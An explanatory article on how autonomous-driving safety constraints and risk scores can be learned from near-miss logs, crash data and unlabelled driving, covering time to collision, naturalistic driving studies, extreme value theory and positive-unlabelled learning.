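# Learning safety constraints for autonomous driving from negative examples and near-miss data

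## What are negative examples, near-misses and safety constraints?

Automated driving systems learn mostly by imitating many hours of competent human driving. A smaller line of research also trains them on what to avoid, using records of near-misses, traffic violations and moments when a safety driver had to take over. The aim is to learn a safety constraint, a condition that rules out some manoeuvres.

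A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a broken-down van 50 m ahead in its lane. The car's planner, the software that chooses its path and speed for the next few seconds, generates four candidate manoeuvres: hold the speed, brake gently, brake firmly, or move into the left lane. The car will hit the van if it holds its speed, and will still hit it, though more slowly, if it brakes gently at 2 m/s². Firm braking stops the car in time on a dry road. The lane change may be safe, or it may cut off a motorcyclist coming up from behind.

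### What the records contain

A negative example is a recorded situation, manoeuvre or drive that carries the label "undesirable". The size of the unit matters a good deal. "Hold the speed, 50 m from the van" is a labelled manoeuvre, and it is clear what was wrong with it. A forty-minute drive with one red light run somewhere in the middle is also a negative example, but most of its moments are blameless. (Statisticians often call whichever class carries labels the "positive" one. The word "negative" keeps its driving sense throughout.)

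Unlabelled data are driving records that nobody has marked as good or bad, and they contain both. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, start with a small set of drives known to be bad, such as ones that run red lights, and a large unlabelled set that ranges from careful to reckless. Saeidi Mobarakeh, Khamidehi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Soft Driving Constraints from Vectorized Scene Embeddings while Imitating Expert Trajectories*, do something similar with single manoeuvres. They have a planner generate many trajectories for a scene, then mark those that collide, leave the map or get needlessly stuck as violations, and the one closest to what the human driver did as acceptable. The rest get no label. In the van example, if the human braked firmly, this scheme would mark holding the speed and braking gently as violations. The lane change would get no label if it hit nothing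 and stayed on the map, though it could still be unsafe.

A near-miss is a traffic conflict that almost ended in a collision. Definitions vary, which affects how events are labelled. In *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, Davis, Hourdos and Xiong quote an international definition of a traffic conflict as road users approaching each other so closely that they risk colliding "if their movements remain unchanged". They also cite the 100-Car study, which recorded ordinary drivers in instrumented cars and defined a near-crash as an event in which someone had to brake, steer or accelerate close to the limit of what the vehicle can do. A driver who is on a collision course with a van and brakes smoothly from 50 m away has been in a conflict but not a near-crash. If the driver looks up late and has to brake as hard as possible, the event is both. Davis and colleagues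 point out that both definitions are partly counterfactual, since whoever applies the label has to judge a crash that did not happen.

Driving logs contain few negative examples or near-misses. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched 6,391,012 miles of logs at the robotaxi company Waymo for rare and difficult scenes. Their automatic criteria picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept roughly 30% of those, leaving about 0.03% of the driving. Not all of these miles contain near-misses, because the criteria covered construction zones and furniture on the road as well as sudden cut-ins. A classifier that marked every mile as ordinary would be right 99.97% of the time but would find none of the rare scenes. Crashes are even rarer. According to Davis and colleagues, even a busy urban intersection may need several years of observation before its crash count is statistically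 meaningful. This is why researchers are interested in near-misses, which fleets usually find by searching recordings for hard braking or swerving.

The scarcity matters more because examples of good driving don't show where bad driving begins. Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for Negative Data*, observe that incident-free data provide no direct supervision about which behaviours to avoid. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, show how small the difference between safe and unsafe driving can be. They searched a library of 16,000 trajectories for ones that failed a rule-based safety check even though their average distance from the human driver's path over four seconds was between 0.3 m and 1 m. They found at least one for 85.8% of their training samples, at a median distance of 0.80 m. An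 imitator that is off by less than a metre looks accurate by most measures of imitation, but it may still have hit another vehicle.

### Time to collision

Long before anyone learned a risk score from data, traffic engineers computed one from motion. A surrogate safety measure is a quantity of this kind, one that stands in for crash risk, and the most common is time to collision (TTC), which Hayward introduced in 1972. It is the time left until two road users meet if both carry on exactly as they are:

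$$\mathrm{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_{\text{car}} - v_{\text{obstacle}}}$$

Here $d$ is the gap from bumper to bumper and the denominator is the closing speed. The formula applies only while the gap is shrinking; *hia-gat* (2026), which labels motorway conflicts this way, also excludes pairs that close at less than 0.5 feet per second. For the van,

$$\mathrm{TTC} = \frac{50\ \text{m}}{20\ \text{m/s} - 0\ \text{m/s}} = 2.5\ \text{s}.$$

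If the car holds its speed for one more second, the gap is 30 m and the TTC is 1.5 s. Davis and colleagues describe an early method in which Swedish researchers counted an urban conflict as serious if the TTC was below 1.5 s when someone began to take evasive action. The experiments in *Traffic Conflicts for Road User Safety Studies* also supported 1.5 s as a reasonable index of hazard.

A known weakness of TTC is that it does not show how hard a car must brake. A car travelling at 10 m/s, 25 m from the van, also has a TTC of 2.5 s but needs only half the deceleration to stop. When the Swedish group went on to study rural intersections, they found they had to take speed into account, and eventually graded severity by TTC divided by closing speed, which tracks the braking required. A full stopping-distance calculation also needs the reaction delay and the grip of the road.

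A deeper problem is that TTC assumes both road users "carry on" as they are. *HERMES* (2026) notes that TTC can therefore raise false alarms when evasive action is already under way, and can miss hazards that do not yet show in anyone's motion. The van example can show both failures. Suppose the driver brakes at a steady 4.2 m/s² from 50 m. The car will stop 2.4 m short, which is tight but controlled. Three seconds in, though, the gap is 8.9 m and the speed is 7.4 m/s, so the TTC is 1.2 s and a 1.5 s rule triggers an alarm. Now suppose the driver changes lanes instead, and a pedestrian is standing still behind the van, about to step into the left lane. The car has no TTC with that pedestrian, because the two would never meet if both kept their current motion.

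### From examples to a veto

A learned risk score is meant to improve on TTC by using more information about the scene. Engineers collect negative examples and any unlabelled driving data they have, then train a model to score how dangerous a situation or manoeuvre is, with higher scores meaning more danger. They choose a threshold for that score. On the road, the system scores each candidate manoeuvre and forbids those above the threshold, and the planner chooses among the rest by its usual criteria of progress and comfort.

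With invented scores for the van, holding the speed might get 0.95, braking gently 0.80, the lane change 0.40 and braking firmly 0.10. A threshold of 0.60 forbids holding the speed and braking gently, and the planner chooses between the other two. If a motorcyclist is in fact alongside and the model has not picked that up, the 0.40 is wrong and the veto does nothing. (TTC runs the other way, since a low value is the dangerous one, but its reciprocal works as a crude score of the same kind: 0.40 per second at 50 m and 0.67 at 30 m.)

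Any threshold makes two sorts of error. The miss rate is the share of dangerous situations that score below it. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe situations that score above it. Suppose a test on 10,000 situations gives these invented counts:

| | Dangerous | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Score above the threshold | 90 | 495 |
| Score below the threshold | 10 | 9,405 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |

The miss rate is 10/100 = 10% and the false-alarm rate is 495/9,900 = 5%. Because safe situations are so much more common, 495 of the 585 alarms, or 85%, are still false. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous cases but also causes more unnecessary stops. At the lowest threshold, the miss rate is zero and the car never moves. Patrikar and colleagues make the same point about driving in general, that remaining stopped is the safest policy but is not competent driving.

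### Three meanings of "constraint"

Researchers use the term "safety constraint" for conditions of very different strength. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) catalogues seven formulations, three of which matter here.

The most popular is a limit on average cost. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial which actions bring reward. The standard model there is the Markov decision process: at each step $t$ the system is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, collects a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the present state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost $c(s_t, a_t)$, the risk assigned to that single moment, and a limit $b$ on its expected total:

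$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le b$$

The policy $\pi$ is the rule the system uses to choose actions, $T$ is the length of the drive, $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later moments less weight, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the drives that the policy produces. Wachi and colleagues attribute this formulation's popularity to reward and cost having the same mathematical form, which lets an algorithm combine them into one weighted sum.

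But a limit on average cost can still allow some severe events. If 999 trips out of 1,000 have zero cost and one ends in a severe event with a cost of 100, the average cost per trip, ignoring the discount, is 100/1,000 = 0.1. That is well within a limit of 0.5, which would allow up to five such events per 1,000 trips.

A stricter reading limits the probability that anything goes wrong during a drive:

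$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\big[\,s_t \in S_{\text{unsafe}}\ \text{for some } t\,\big] \le \delta$$

where $S_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the set of unsafe states. The fleet above has a violation probability of 0.001 per trip, so it meets a limit of $\delta = 0.01$ and breaks one of $\delta = 0.0001$, whatever number anyone attaches to the severity. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that a well-chosen cost can make an average limit imply a probability limit, but that the two are not equivalent. If each unsafe moment costs 1, the expected number of unsafe moments is always at least as large as the probability of having any, so keeping the first below $\delta$ keeps the second below it too. The converse fails. Let one trip in 1,000 contain 600 unsafe moments in a row: the probability is still 0.001, while the average cost is 0.6 and breaks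 the limit of 0.5.

The third meaning is a limit on every manoeuvre:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\big[\,c(s_t,a_t) \le \xi\,\big] = 1 \quad \text{for every } t$$

where $\xi$ is the largest cost allowed at any moment. This is the hard constraint, which no gain in travel time can buy off and no run of 999 good trips can offset. In practice a safety filter enforces it, a component that checks each proposed manoeuvre and replaces those that break the condition. According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), hard constraints suit cases where a single violation is catastrophic, with collisions in driving as an example, but they need accurate models and tend to be conservative. Most research has gone the other way. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that the majority of work treats safety as a soft constraint, one more term in what the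 system optimises.

The veto in the van example has the form of the third meaning because it always applies to every candidate manoeuvre. However, it limits only the score. At the miss rate in the table, a filter that blocks every manoeuvre scoring above the threshold would still pass ten of the hundred dangerous ones, because those ten score too low to be blocked.

### Why learn constraints at all?

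Engineers mostly write safety constraints by hand instead of learning them. *How To Not Drive* (Rezaee and Yadmellat, 2021) called manual design of a planner's costs and constraints common practice, and proposed an add-on module that learns the constraints from human driving instead. Written rules have repeatedly turned out to be incomplete. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applied eight simple sanity checks to reward functions from earlier driving research and found flaws in nearly all of them.

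More recent evidence comes from EPDMS, the extended version of the PDM score, which many researchers use to grade planned trajectories. *DriveCritic* (2025) explains that EPDMS multiplies penalties for safety violations by a weighted average of terms such as progress and comfort, so one hard violation reduces the whole score to zero. According to *SafeDrive* (2026), the original PDM score ignored traffic lights and penalised a planner for breaking a rule even when the human driver in the same scene had also broken it. EPDMS fixed both problems, but its scores still differ from human judgements. *DriveJudge* (2026) had human annotators judge driving clips, and to match the score to their judgements it had to switch off individual rules in clips where they gave reasonable driving a low mark. Xu and colleagues describe scenes in which a car sensibly puts two wheels off the road to avoid an emergency,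 which scores like EPDMS penalise heavily, and one with a flock of birds, for which nobody can sensibly measure a time to collision.

The argument for learning safety constraints is that drivers recognise danger they cannot easily put into a formula, and that near-misses and takeovers record that recognition. This argument is good when people supply the labels but weaker when rules do, as is often the case. Saeidi Mobarakeh and colleagues label negatives by checking for collision, leaving the map and getting stuck, and Zhang and colleagues count a trajectory as negative when its EPDMS is zero. The car with two wheels off the road could end up among those negatives, unless the human driver also left the road, and a model trained on them would then learn the rule's mistake.

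## What do near-miss logs record, and do near-misses predict crashes?

Most near-miss labels combine rules and human judgement. In the large studies of everyday driving, a rule flags moments in the sensor data, and a person then watches the video to decide what happened.

### How an event gets into the log

A naturalistic driving study uses cameras and sensors fitted to cars to record ordinary people's everyday driving. *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, Phase II* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006) reports on one such study, which ran around Washington, D.C., for about a year. The 100-Car study covered about 2 million miles and more than 42,000 hours of driving, according to Virginia Tech's *100-car Naturalistic Driving Study tracks drivers for a year* (2005).

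Nobody could watch all the video, so the researchers wrote triggers to flag moments for review. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) describes them in detail. Braking at 0.6 g or more set one off (1 g is 9.8 m/s²), as did a sideways acceleration of 0.7 g. Braking between 0.4 g and 0.5 g counted only if the time to collision (TTC) with the vehicle ahead was 4 s or less and the gap was under 100 feet. Other triggers caught quick swerves and cars closing fast from behind, and drivers could also press a button. For each trigger, a reviewer watched the minute before and the half-minute after. The team chose sensitive settings to miss few real events, so they had to view more than 110,000 triggers to confirm 10,548 events.

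In the earlier van example, the driver who brakes at 4.2 m/s² (0.43 g) from 50 m sets off a trigger because the TTC is short, and the reviewer has to recognise the stop as controlled. The driver who looks up late, at 30 m, needs 6.7 m/s² (0.68 g) to stop in time, and braking that hard is enough by itself to set off a trigger. A third driver never looks up and misses the van only because it pulls away at the last moment. This driver doesn't brake, so no trigger fires.

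The 100-Car reviewers found 761 near-crashes, defined earlier as events requiring a rapid evasive manoeuvre close to the vehicle's limits. They also found 69 crashes, plus another 13 with incomplete data, counting any contact that measurably transferred energy as a crash. Of the 69, 36 were light contacts or tyre strikes, and only 12 were reported to the police.

The second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP2) was much larger, with more than 3,300 vehicles in six US states between 2010 and 2013. TRB's *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?* gives its total as about 35 million miles. *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) reproduces SHRP2's definition of a near-crash, which also requires a rapid evasive manoeuvre but omits the words about the limits of the vehicle. *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating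 of Near-Crash Severity* (McClafferty and Walker, 2024) lists the four criteria that reviewers apply: there was no crash, the manoeuvre that caused the conflict was not planned (unless it led to an unexpected conflict), somebody needed to take evasive action, and that action needed to be rapid. As a guide, "rapid" means 2 seconds or less between the start of the reaction and the potential impact.

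In *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*, Hankey, Perez and McClafferty (2016) ran a dozen trigger algorithms on 5,512,900 trip files and, after manual checks, identified 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes. Jiao and colleagues list 1,942 crashes and 6,953 near-crashes for the same database. The cars had stopped recording in 2013, so the extra events must come from further review or changes in labelling. The number of near-misses in a log therefore depends partly on how thoroughly people have searched for them.

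Many of these events are also hard to use for training or testing a risk score. Jiao and colleagues had to reconstruct the vehicles' paths from speed, acceleration and forward radar data, and they dropped conflicts with vehicles behind or with shapeless obstacles such as kerbs. They kept 4,593 near-crashes, about two-thirds of the original near-crashes, but only 282 crashes, 15% of the original crashes.

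Dashcam collections are made from videos that people choose to post online. The five in Jiao and colleagues' survey range from 620 to 4,677 events, and a sixth collection, from surveillance cameras, has 1,416. These totals may include near-crashes as well as crashes, but near-crashes are not counted separately and have no common definition. Most of the clips show only 3 to 5 seconds before the impact, compared with at least 20 seconds in SHRP2. Only one collection includes ordinary driving for comparison, so the others cannot be used to measure a false-alarm rate.

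Logs record a takeover when a safety driver takes control from an automated system. A takeover shows that the driver was worried, though some drivers worry earlier than others. On a test track, engineers stage the encounter themselves, for instance by pulling a dummy pedestrian into the car's path. They know exactly what happened and can repeat it, but they also choose how often each danger occurs, so a count from a track doesn't measure frequency on the road. Simulation has the same limitation, and simulated drivers may not behave like real ones. Guo and colleagues cite simulation work with roughly 20,000 conflicts for every crash, compared with 11 near-crashes per crash in the 100-Car data and fewer than 4 in SHRP2. Definitions explain much of the gap (SHRP2 counts one tyre unintentionally leaving the road as a crash), but there is still no general ratio of near-misses to crashes.

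Crash reports cover the most important events in the least detail. Guo (2010) notes in *Estimating Crash Risk Using Naturalistic Driving Study Data* that police hear of only a small proportion of accidents and rely on what drivers and witnesses remember. Patrikar and colleagues add that the reports' narratives are unstructured, written in the third person and hard to match to what a car's sensors would have recorded. Other researchers have turned such reports into simulations, but Patrikar and colleagues doubt that the simulations are realistic enough to support a safety claim.

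### Do near-crashes and crashes go together?

Guo and colleagues set two conditions for using near-crashes in place of crashes. Near-crashes should come about in the same way as crashes, and the numbers of each should rise and fall together.

The second condition holds up fairly well for drivers. Each additional near-crash in a driver's record went with a 23% higher crash frequency. It also holds for weather and lighting, where the ratio of crashes to near-crashes showed no significant variation. The ratio did vary with traffic density, road alignment and road surface. It varies far more between types of conflict, as these counts from the 100-Car study show:

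| Conflict with | Crashes | Near-crashes | Near-crashes per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | 15 | 380 | 25 |
| Vehicle behind | 12 | 70 | 6 |
| Vehicle in adjacent lane | 1 | 115 | 115 |
| Nobody else (single vehicle) | 24 | 48 | 2 |
| Parked vehicle | 4 | 5 | 1.3 |
| Object or obstacle | 9 | 6 | 0.7 |
| All types, including those not shown | 69 | 761 | 11 |

Parked vehicles and obstacles, which the broken-down van resembles, account for 13 of the 69 crashes (19%) but only 11 of the 761 near-crashes (1.4%). A risk score trained on the near-crashes would have many examples of traffic ahead but very few resembling a van standing in the lane.

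Guo and colleagues use invented numbers to show why a varying ratio causes trouble. Suppose drivers were distracted in 10 of 15 crashes, and in 50 of 150 samples of ordinary driving. The odds ratio compares the odds of distraction in the two groups:

$$\frac{10/5}{50/100} = 4$$

If we add 45 near-crashes and drivers were distracted in 30 of them, the same proportion as in the crashes, the combined odds ratio is still 4. The 95% confidence interval narrows from 1.35–11.79 to 2.13–7.52, which is the benefit researchers hope for. But if drivers were distracted in only 15 of the near-crashes, the odds ratio falls to (25/35)/(50/100) = 1.43, with an interval of 0.77–2.63. Because that interval includes 1, distraction is no longer a statistically significant risk factor.

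In the 100-Car data, adding near-crashes always made the odds ratios smaller. Guo and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, because a factor that still looks dangerous in the combined data is probably at least that dangerous in crashes. That reasoning is fine for a study that looks for risk factors. But if a risk score used to veto manoeuvres underrates the factors that turn a close call into a crash, it will score some of the worst situations too low.

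Knipling's *Naturalistic Driving Events* reviews the same data and reaches a much harsher conclusion. Weather conditions in near-crashes and crashes had a correlation of 0.99, but the types of conflict correlated at only 0.44 and the events that set them off at 0.18. He adds that this was an easy test, because the crashes were mostly minor and came from the same drivers and sensors as the near-crashes. The gap is wider in lorry safety, his own field. In one set of 915 lorry events, mostly not crashes, a sleeping driver was the immediate cause of 0.1%, against 3.8% of serious lorry crashes. Another study found more events when drivers were less drowsy. Knipling's explanation is that the recording triggers detect evasive manoeuvres, which require an alert driver.

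Data from SHRP 2 support the same conclusion. According to *Applying the Crash Trifecta Approach to SHRP 2 Data*, unsafe driving behaviour was present in 70% of crashes and 52% of near-crashes. Unsafe behaviour together with a moment's inattention contributed to more than 25% of crashes, but only 5% of near-crashes.

The most recent study is more favourable. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026), from the National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence, rated 2,000 SHRP2 near-crashes by severity and compared them with crashes and ordinary driving. It concluded that near-crashes can inform safety models for events of high and moderate severity, and left extreme crashes to future work. Another option is to predict the ratio of crashes to near-crashes from the context and the event, as the statistical model in *Crashes and crash‐surrogate events*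 does. The model's predicted crash frequencies were reasonably close to the observed ones, but it was tested on only 13 crashes and 38 near-crashes.

Knipling himself accepts that particular events can stand in for particular crashes, such as hard braking for front-end collisions in traffic. That seems about right, since the evidence supports matching near-crashes to crashes of the same type but gives little reason to trust that a mixed set of near-crashes represents serious crashes in general.

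### What the evasive action hides

Even within one type of conflict, crashes and near-crashes differ in how often the driver reacts, and more data of the same sort won't remove that difference. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, the driver reacted in all 377 near-crashes for which Guo and colleagues had the information, but in only 5 of 14 crashes. They do not count this against near-crashes, because they regard the driver's reaction as a response to the danger, not one of its causes. Knipling objects that standard classifications of crash causes include falling asleep, failing to notice a hazard and responding badly, all of which are failures to react properly. The objection matters for a driving system because a safety filter is supposed to prevent late or missing reactions, among other things.

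The evasive action also changes what the log records. If the driver who looked up at 30 m brakes hard enough, the log shows a car that stopped just short of a van. It does not show the 20 m/s collision that would have happened without braking, or whether gentler braking would have been enough. McClafferty and Walker note that drivers often brake or swerve harder than they need to, so the force of the reaction is a poor measure of the danger.

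A model can learn the wrong signal from this if engineers label the whole clip as a negative example. The hard braking is the most distinctive thing in the clip, and a model can separate near-crashes from ordinary driving very well just by detecting it. Its risk score will be high during the manoeuvre that prevented the crash and low a second earlier, when the driver was still looking away. A system that used this score to veto actions could forbid emergency braking.

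Training only on the part of the clip before the reaction partly solves this problem. The SHRP2 annotations allow this because they mark when an event started and when the driver reacted. Engineers can also work out what would have happened without the reaction. For the van, the TTC at 30 m is enough to determine this. For a pedestrian or a merging car, they have to guess what the other person would have done, and the label's accuracy depends on that guess.

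### From near-misses to a crash rate

Researchers can use extreme value theory to estimate how often crashes happen from a log that may contain none. This branch of statistics deals with the largest or smallest values in a data set, and engineers also use it to estimate the likelihood of floods higher than any on record.

Start with a measure of closeness, such as the lowest TTC that each encounter reached. Choose a cut-off, say 1.5 s, and keep only the encounters that went below it. For each of these, let $Y$ be how far below the cut-off it went, so that a lowest TTC of 1.2 s gives $Y = 0.3$ s and contact corresponds to $Y = 1.5$ s. If the cut-off is extreme enough, then under fairly general conditions the values of $Y$ approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

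$$P(Y > y \mid Y > 0) = \Big(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale $\sigma$ controls how quickly the probability falls, and the shape $\xi$ controls whether the tail is long or ends. When $\xi = 0$, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$. Once $\sigma$ and $\xi$ are fitted to the encounters in the log, the formula gives the probability at $y = 1.5$ s.

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 encounters (2%) went below 1.5 s, by 0.25 s on average. With $\xi = 0$, the best estimate of $\sigma$ is this average, and

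$$P(\text{contact}) = 0.02 \times e^{-1.5/0.25} = 0.02 \times 0.0025 = 0.00005$$

That is about 50 crashes per million encounters, estimated from a log with no crashes. The next table keeps the average at 0.25 s and changes only the shape. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Shape $\xi$ | Encounters expected below 1.0 s | Encounters expected below 0.5 s | Estimated crashes per million encounters |
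|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 26 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 27 | 2 | 8 |
| 0 | 27 | 4 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 27 | 5 | 121 |

In a sample of 200 close encounters, these rows differ by about four events below 0.5 s, so an engineer could hardly tell them apart. Yet their estimated crash rates range from zero to 121 per million.

The extrapolation assumes that the curve keeps its shape from the observed near-misses to contact. This requires crashes to be near-misses that went slightly further, with drivers reacting in much the same way. In the 100-Car data on conflicts with a vehicle ahead, 9 of the 14 drivers who crashed didn't react at all, which is a reason to doubt the assumption. If one driver in 10,000 never looked up, those drivers would add 100 crashes per million encounters but hardly any near-misses, so the fitted curve would leave those crashes out. More near-miss data would make the estimate more precise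 but wouldn't correct this error.

Jiao and colleagues use extreme value theory for a less ambitious purpose, to grade how unusually small a gap is for its circumstances. If $p$ is the probability that a comparable encounter has a larger gap, the chance that this gap is the smallest of $n$ is $p^n$. If only 1% of comparable encounters have a smaller gap, $p^n = 0.99^n$, which falls to one half at $n = 69$. For a more extreme gap, it reaches one half at a larger $n$. This value of $n$ ranks encounters by danger and can be used to set a threshold, but it does not by itself give a crash rate.

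### What public reports add

Most fleet logs are private, but in December 2026 Singapore's Land Transport Authority (LTA) published its first quarterly report on automated vehicles, which CNA's *Seven autonomous vehicle incidents flagged in LTA’s first report* summarises. From January to September, 30 vehicles drove around 189,300 km autonomously. Four of the seven incidents happened in October and November, so they don't count toward a rate for that distance. The third quarter had three incidents, or one per 32,900 km, but three incidents are too few for any statistics.

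The near-miss happened on 5 November, when a Grab vehicle turned left on a green light with two pedestrians at the crossing. When one of them started to cross, the vehicle detected the movement, braked and steered slightly to the right. The safety operator braked and steered further at about the same time. This account does not show whether the vehicle would have left enough room without the operator's intervention, so it is unclear whether the near-miss label applies to the system's manoeuvre or only to the situation.

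Another incident could be classified differently by LTA and SHRP2. A Grab vehicle braked for a green light, and two vehicles behind it also had to brake. LTA treats this as a traffic violation. SHRP2's reviewers would have called it a near-crash if either of the following drivers had to brake rapidly to avoid a crash. A public list like this is useful because it includes events without injury, which LTA leaves out of its headline accident figures. CNA also reports how operators responded. Grab, for example, stopped testing at all similar crossings while it reviewed the vehicle's left turns. But engineers would need the recorded speeds and distances for each entry to train or calibrate a risk score.

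The United States requires companies to report crashes involving automation, but these reports are hard to compare with human crash records because they include many minor contacts that a human driver would never mention to the police. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with this by reading the crash narratives and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash. They classed only 22% of the crash involvements as reportable or possibly reportable. On that basis, Waymo's driverless vehicles had a rate of police-reportable crashes 68% lower than human drivers in the same areas and years. Teoh and colleagues call this hand-coding unsustainable as the number of incidents grows. Near-misses would probably be even harder to code, because there is no contact to describe.

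## Can a risk score be learned when only the undesirable examples are labelled?

Negative examples alone are not enough to train a useful risk score. Training adjusts a model until its scores match the labels, so if every label is "dangerous", the model can match them all by giving every situation the top score. Adding more near-misses doesn't change that. Behind a broken-down van, such a model would rule out firm braking along with every other action.

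Bayes' rule shows what is missing:

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid x) = \frac{p \; P(x \mid \text{dangerous})}{P(x)}$$

Here $x$ is the recorded situation and $p$ is the share of all situations that are dangerous. A near-miss log shows how often dangerous situations look like $x$, $P(x \mid \text{dangerous})$, but not how often driving situations in general look like $x$, $P(x)$.

### Modelling where the near-misses lie

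A one-class method still uses only near-misses, but it estimates how densely they cluster around each situation instead of separating dangerous situations from safe ones. This density is the risk score. A density must add up to 1 over all situations, which rules out the trivial solution of giving every situation a high score.

A one-class score leaves out $P(x)$, so it is high for anything common before a near-miss, dangerous or not. Suppose 85% of near-misses happen on dry roads and 15% on wet roads, while 95% of all driving is on dry roads and 5% on wet roads. The score rates dry roads almost six times as high as wet ones. Dividing by how common each condition is gives 0.85/0.95 ≈ 0.9 for dry roads and 0.15/0.05 = 3 for wet ones, so wet roads are more than three times as dangerous.

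A one-class model trained on the 100-Car near-crashes would have the same problem. It would rate following another car in traffic as far riskier than approaching a stationary van, only because the log contains many more conflicts with traffic ahead.

### Adding unlabelled driving

Unlabelled driving data makes up for the lack of labelled safe examples because it shows how often each situation comes up. Statisticians call this positive-unlabelled (PU) learning, where "positive" means the labelled class, here the dangerous one.

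Suppose first that every situation had a label. Training would then minimise the average penalty

$$L = p\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{dangerous}}[\ell_1] + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}[\ell_0]$$

where $\ell_1$ is the penalty for a low score on a dangerous situation and $\ell_0$ is the penalty for a high score on a safe one. The labelled near-misses supply the first average. There are no labelled safe situations to supply the second, so engineers have to work it out from the unlabelled pool. If they treat the whole pool as safe, the average penalty is

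$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{pool}}[\ell_0] = p\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{dangerous}}[\ell_0] + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}[\ell_0]$$

The first term on the right comes from the dangerous situations hidden in the pool. If the labelled near-misses resemble the hidden ones, engineers can compute this term from them and subtract it. Substituting the result into the first equation gives

$$L = p\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{dangerous}}[\ell_1] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{pool}}[\ell_0] - p\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{dangerous}}[\ell_0]$$

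which requires only the near-misses, the pool and a value for $p$.

The earlier table of 10,000 invented situations, which had 585 alarms (5.85% of the pool), can serve as a check. Suppose nobody knows which alarms are false, but engineers know that $p$ is 1% and that 90% of a separate set of labelled near-misses score above the threshold. Correct alarms then make up 1% × 90% = 0.90% of the pool, which leaves 4.95%, or 495 false alarms, the same number as in the table.

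Because danger is rare, misses and false alarms cannot count equally in training. In the same table, the filter makes 505 errors, while a model that calls everything safe makes only 100. The filter does better only if each miss counts for more than 5.5 false alarms. Engineers therefore have to give misses more weight in training or set the threshold separately.

### When the estimate falls below zero

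The subtraction can go badly wrong with a large neural network, because the network can memorise the labelled near-misses and give them high scores while giving almost everything in the pool low ones. Suppose near-misses make up 1% of the pool. If all the labelled near-misses score above the threshold but only 0.3% of the pool does, the estimated share of false alarms is 0.3% − 1% × 100% = −0.7%. A share cannot be negative, but training continues to push the estimate down because a lower estimate still reduces the loss. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) points out that if the penalty has no upper limit, the estimate may fall without limit.

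Their correction stops the estimated contribution of the safe situations at zero:

$$\tilde{L} = p\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{dangerous}}[\ell_1] + \max\big\{0,\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{pool}}[\ell_0] - p\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{dangerous}}[\ell_0]\big\}$$

The algorithm trains on small batches of data. When a batch makes the difference negative, the algorithm takes a step that raises it. The corrected estimate is slightly too high on average, but Kiryo and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks exponentially as the amount of data grows.

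They demonstrated the problem by training a network to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. Without the correction, the training loss fell below zero while the loss on new digits rose. With the correction, the network ended with the lowest loss on new digits, below that of a network trained on 100 labelled even digits and 50 labelled odd ones.

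Kiryo and colleagues also tested the algorithm with values of $p$ that were wrong by up to 20%. Underestimating $p$ did more harm than overestimating it, and on one set of photographs a value 20% too high gave the best result. They suggest that a larger $p$ moves the method further from the uncorrected version, which overfits.

This is only weak reassurance for driving, because the labelled class made up between 40% and 50% of all examples in their data sets, while dangerous moments are a tiny fraction of driving. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) addresses the case of a rare labelled class, where the estimated term can fall far below zero. It develops a different loss for pools whose hidden examples are hard to separate from the rest.

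### What a simple classifier measures

*Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) presents a simpler method. Engineers take one pool of driving data in which the fleet has logged some of the dangerous situations, and train an ordinary classifier to separate the logged situations from the rest of the pool. They make no correction during training for the dangerous situations that nobody logged.

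The output of this classifier estimates the probability that a situation like $x$ gets logged. If the fleet logs only dangerous situations, that probability is a product:

$$P(\text{logged} \mid x) = P(\text{dangerous} \mid x) \times P(\text{logged} \mid \text{dangerous}, x)$$

If the last factor is the same number $c$ for every dangerous situation, the classifier's output is $c$ times the true risk, and dividing by $c$ recovers the risk.

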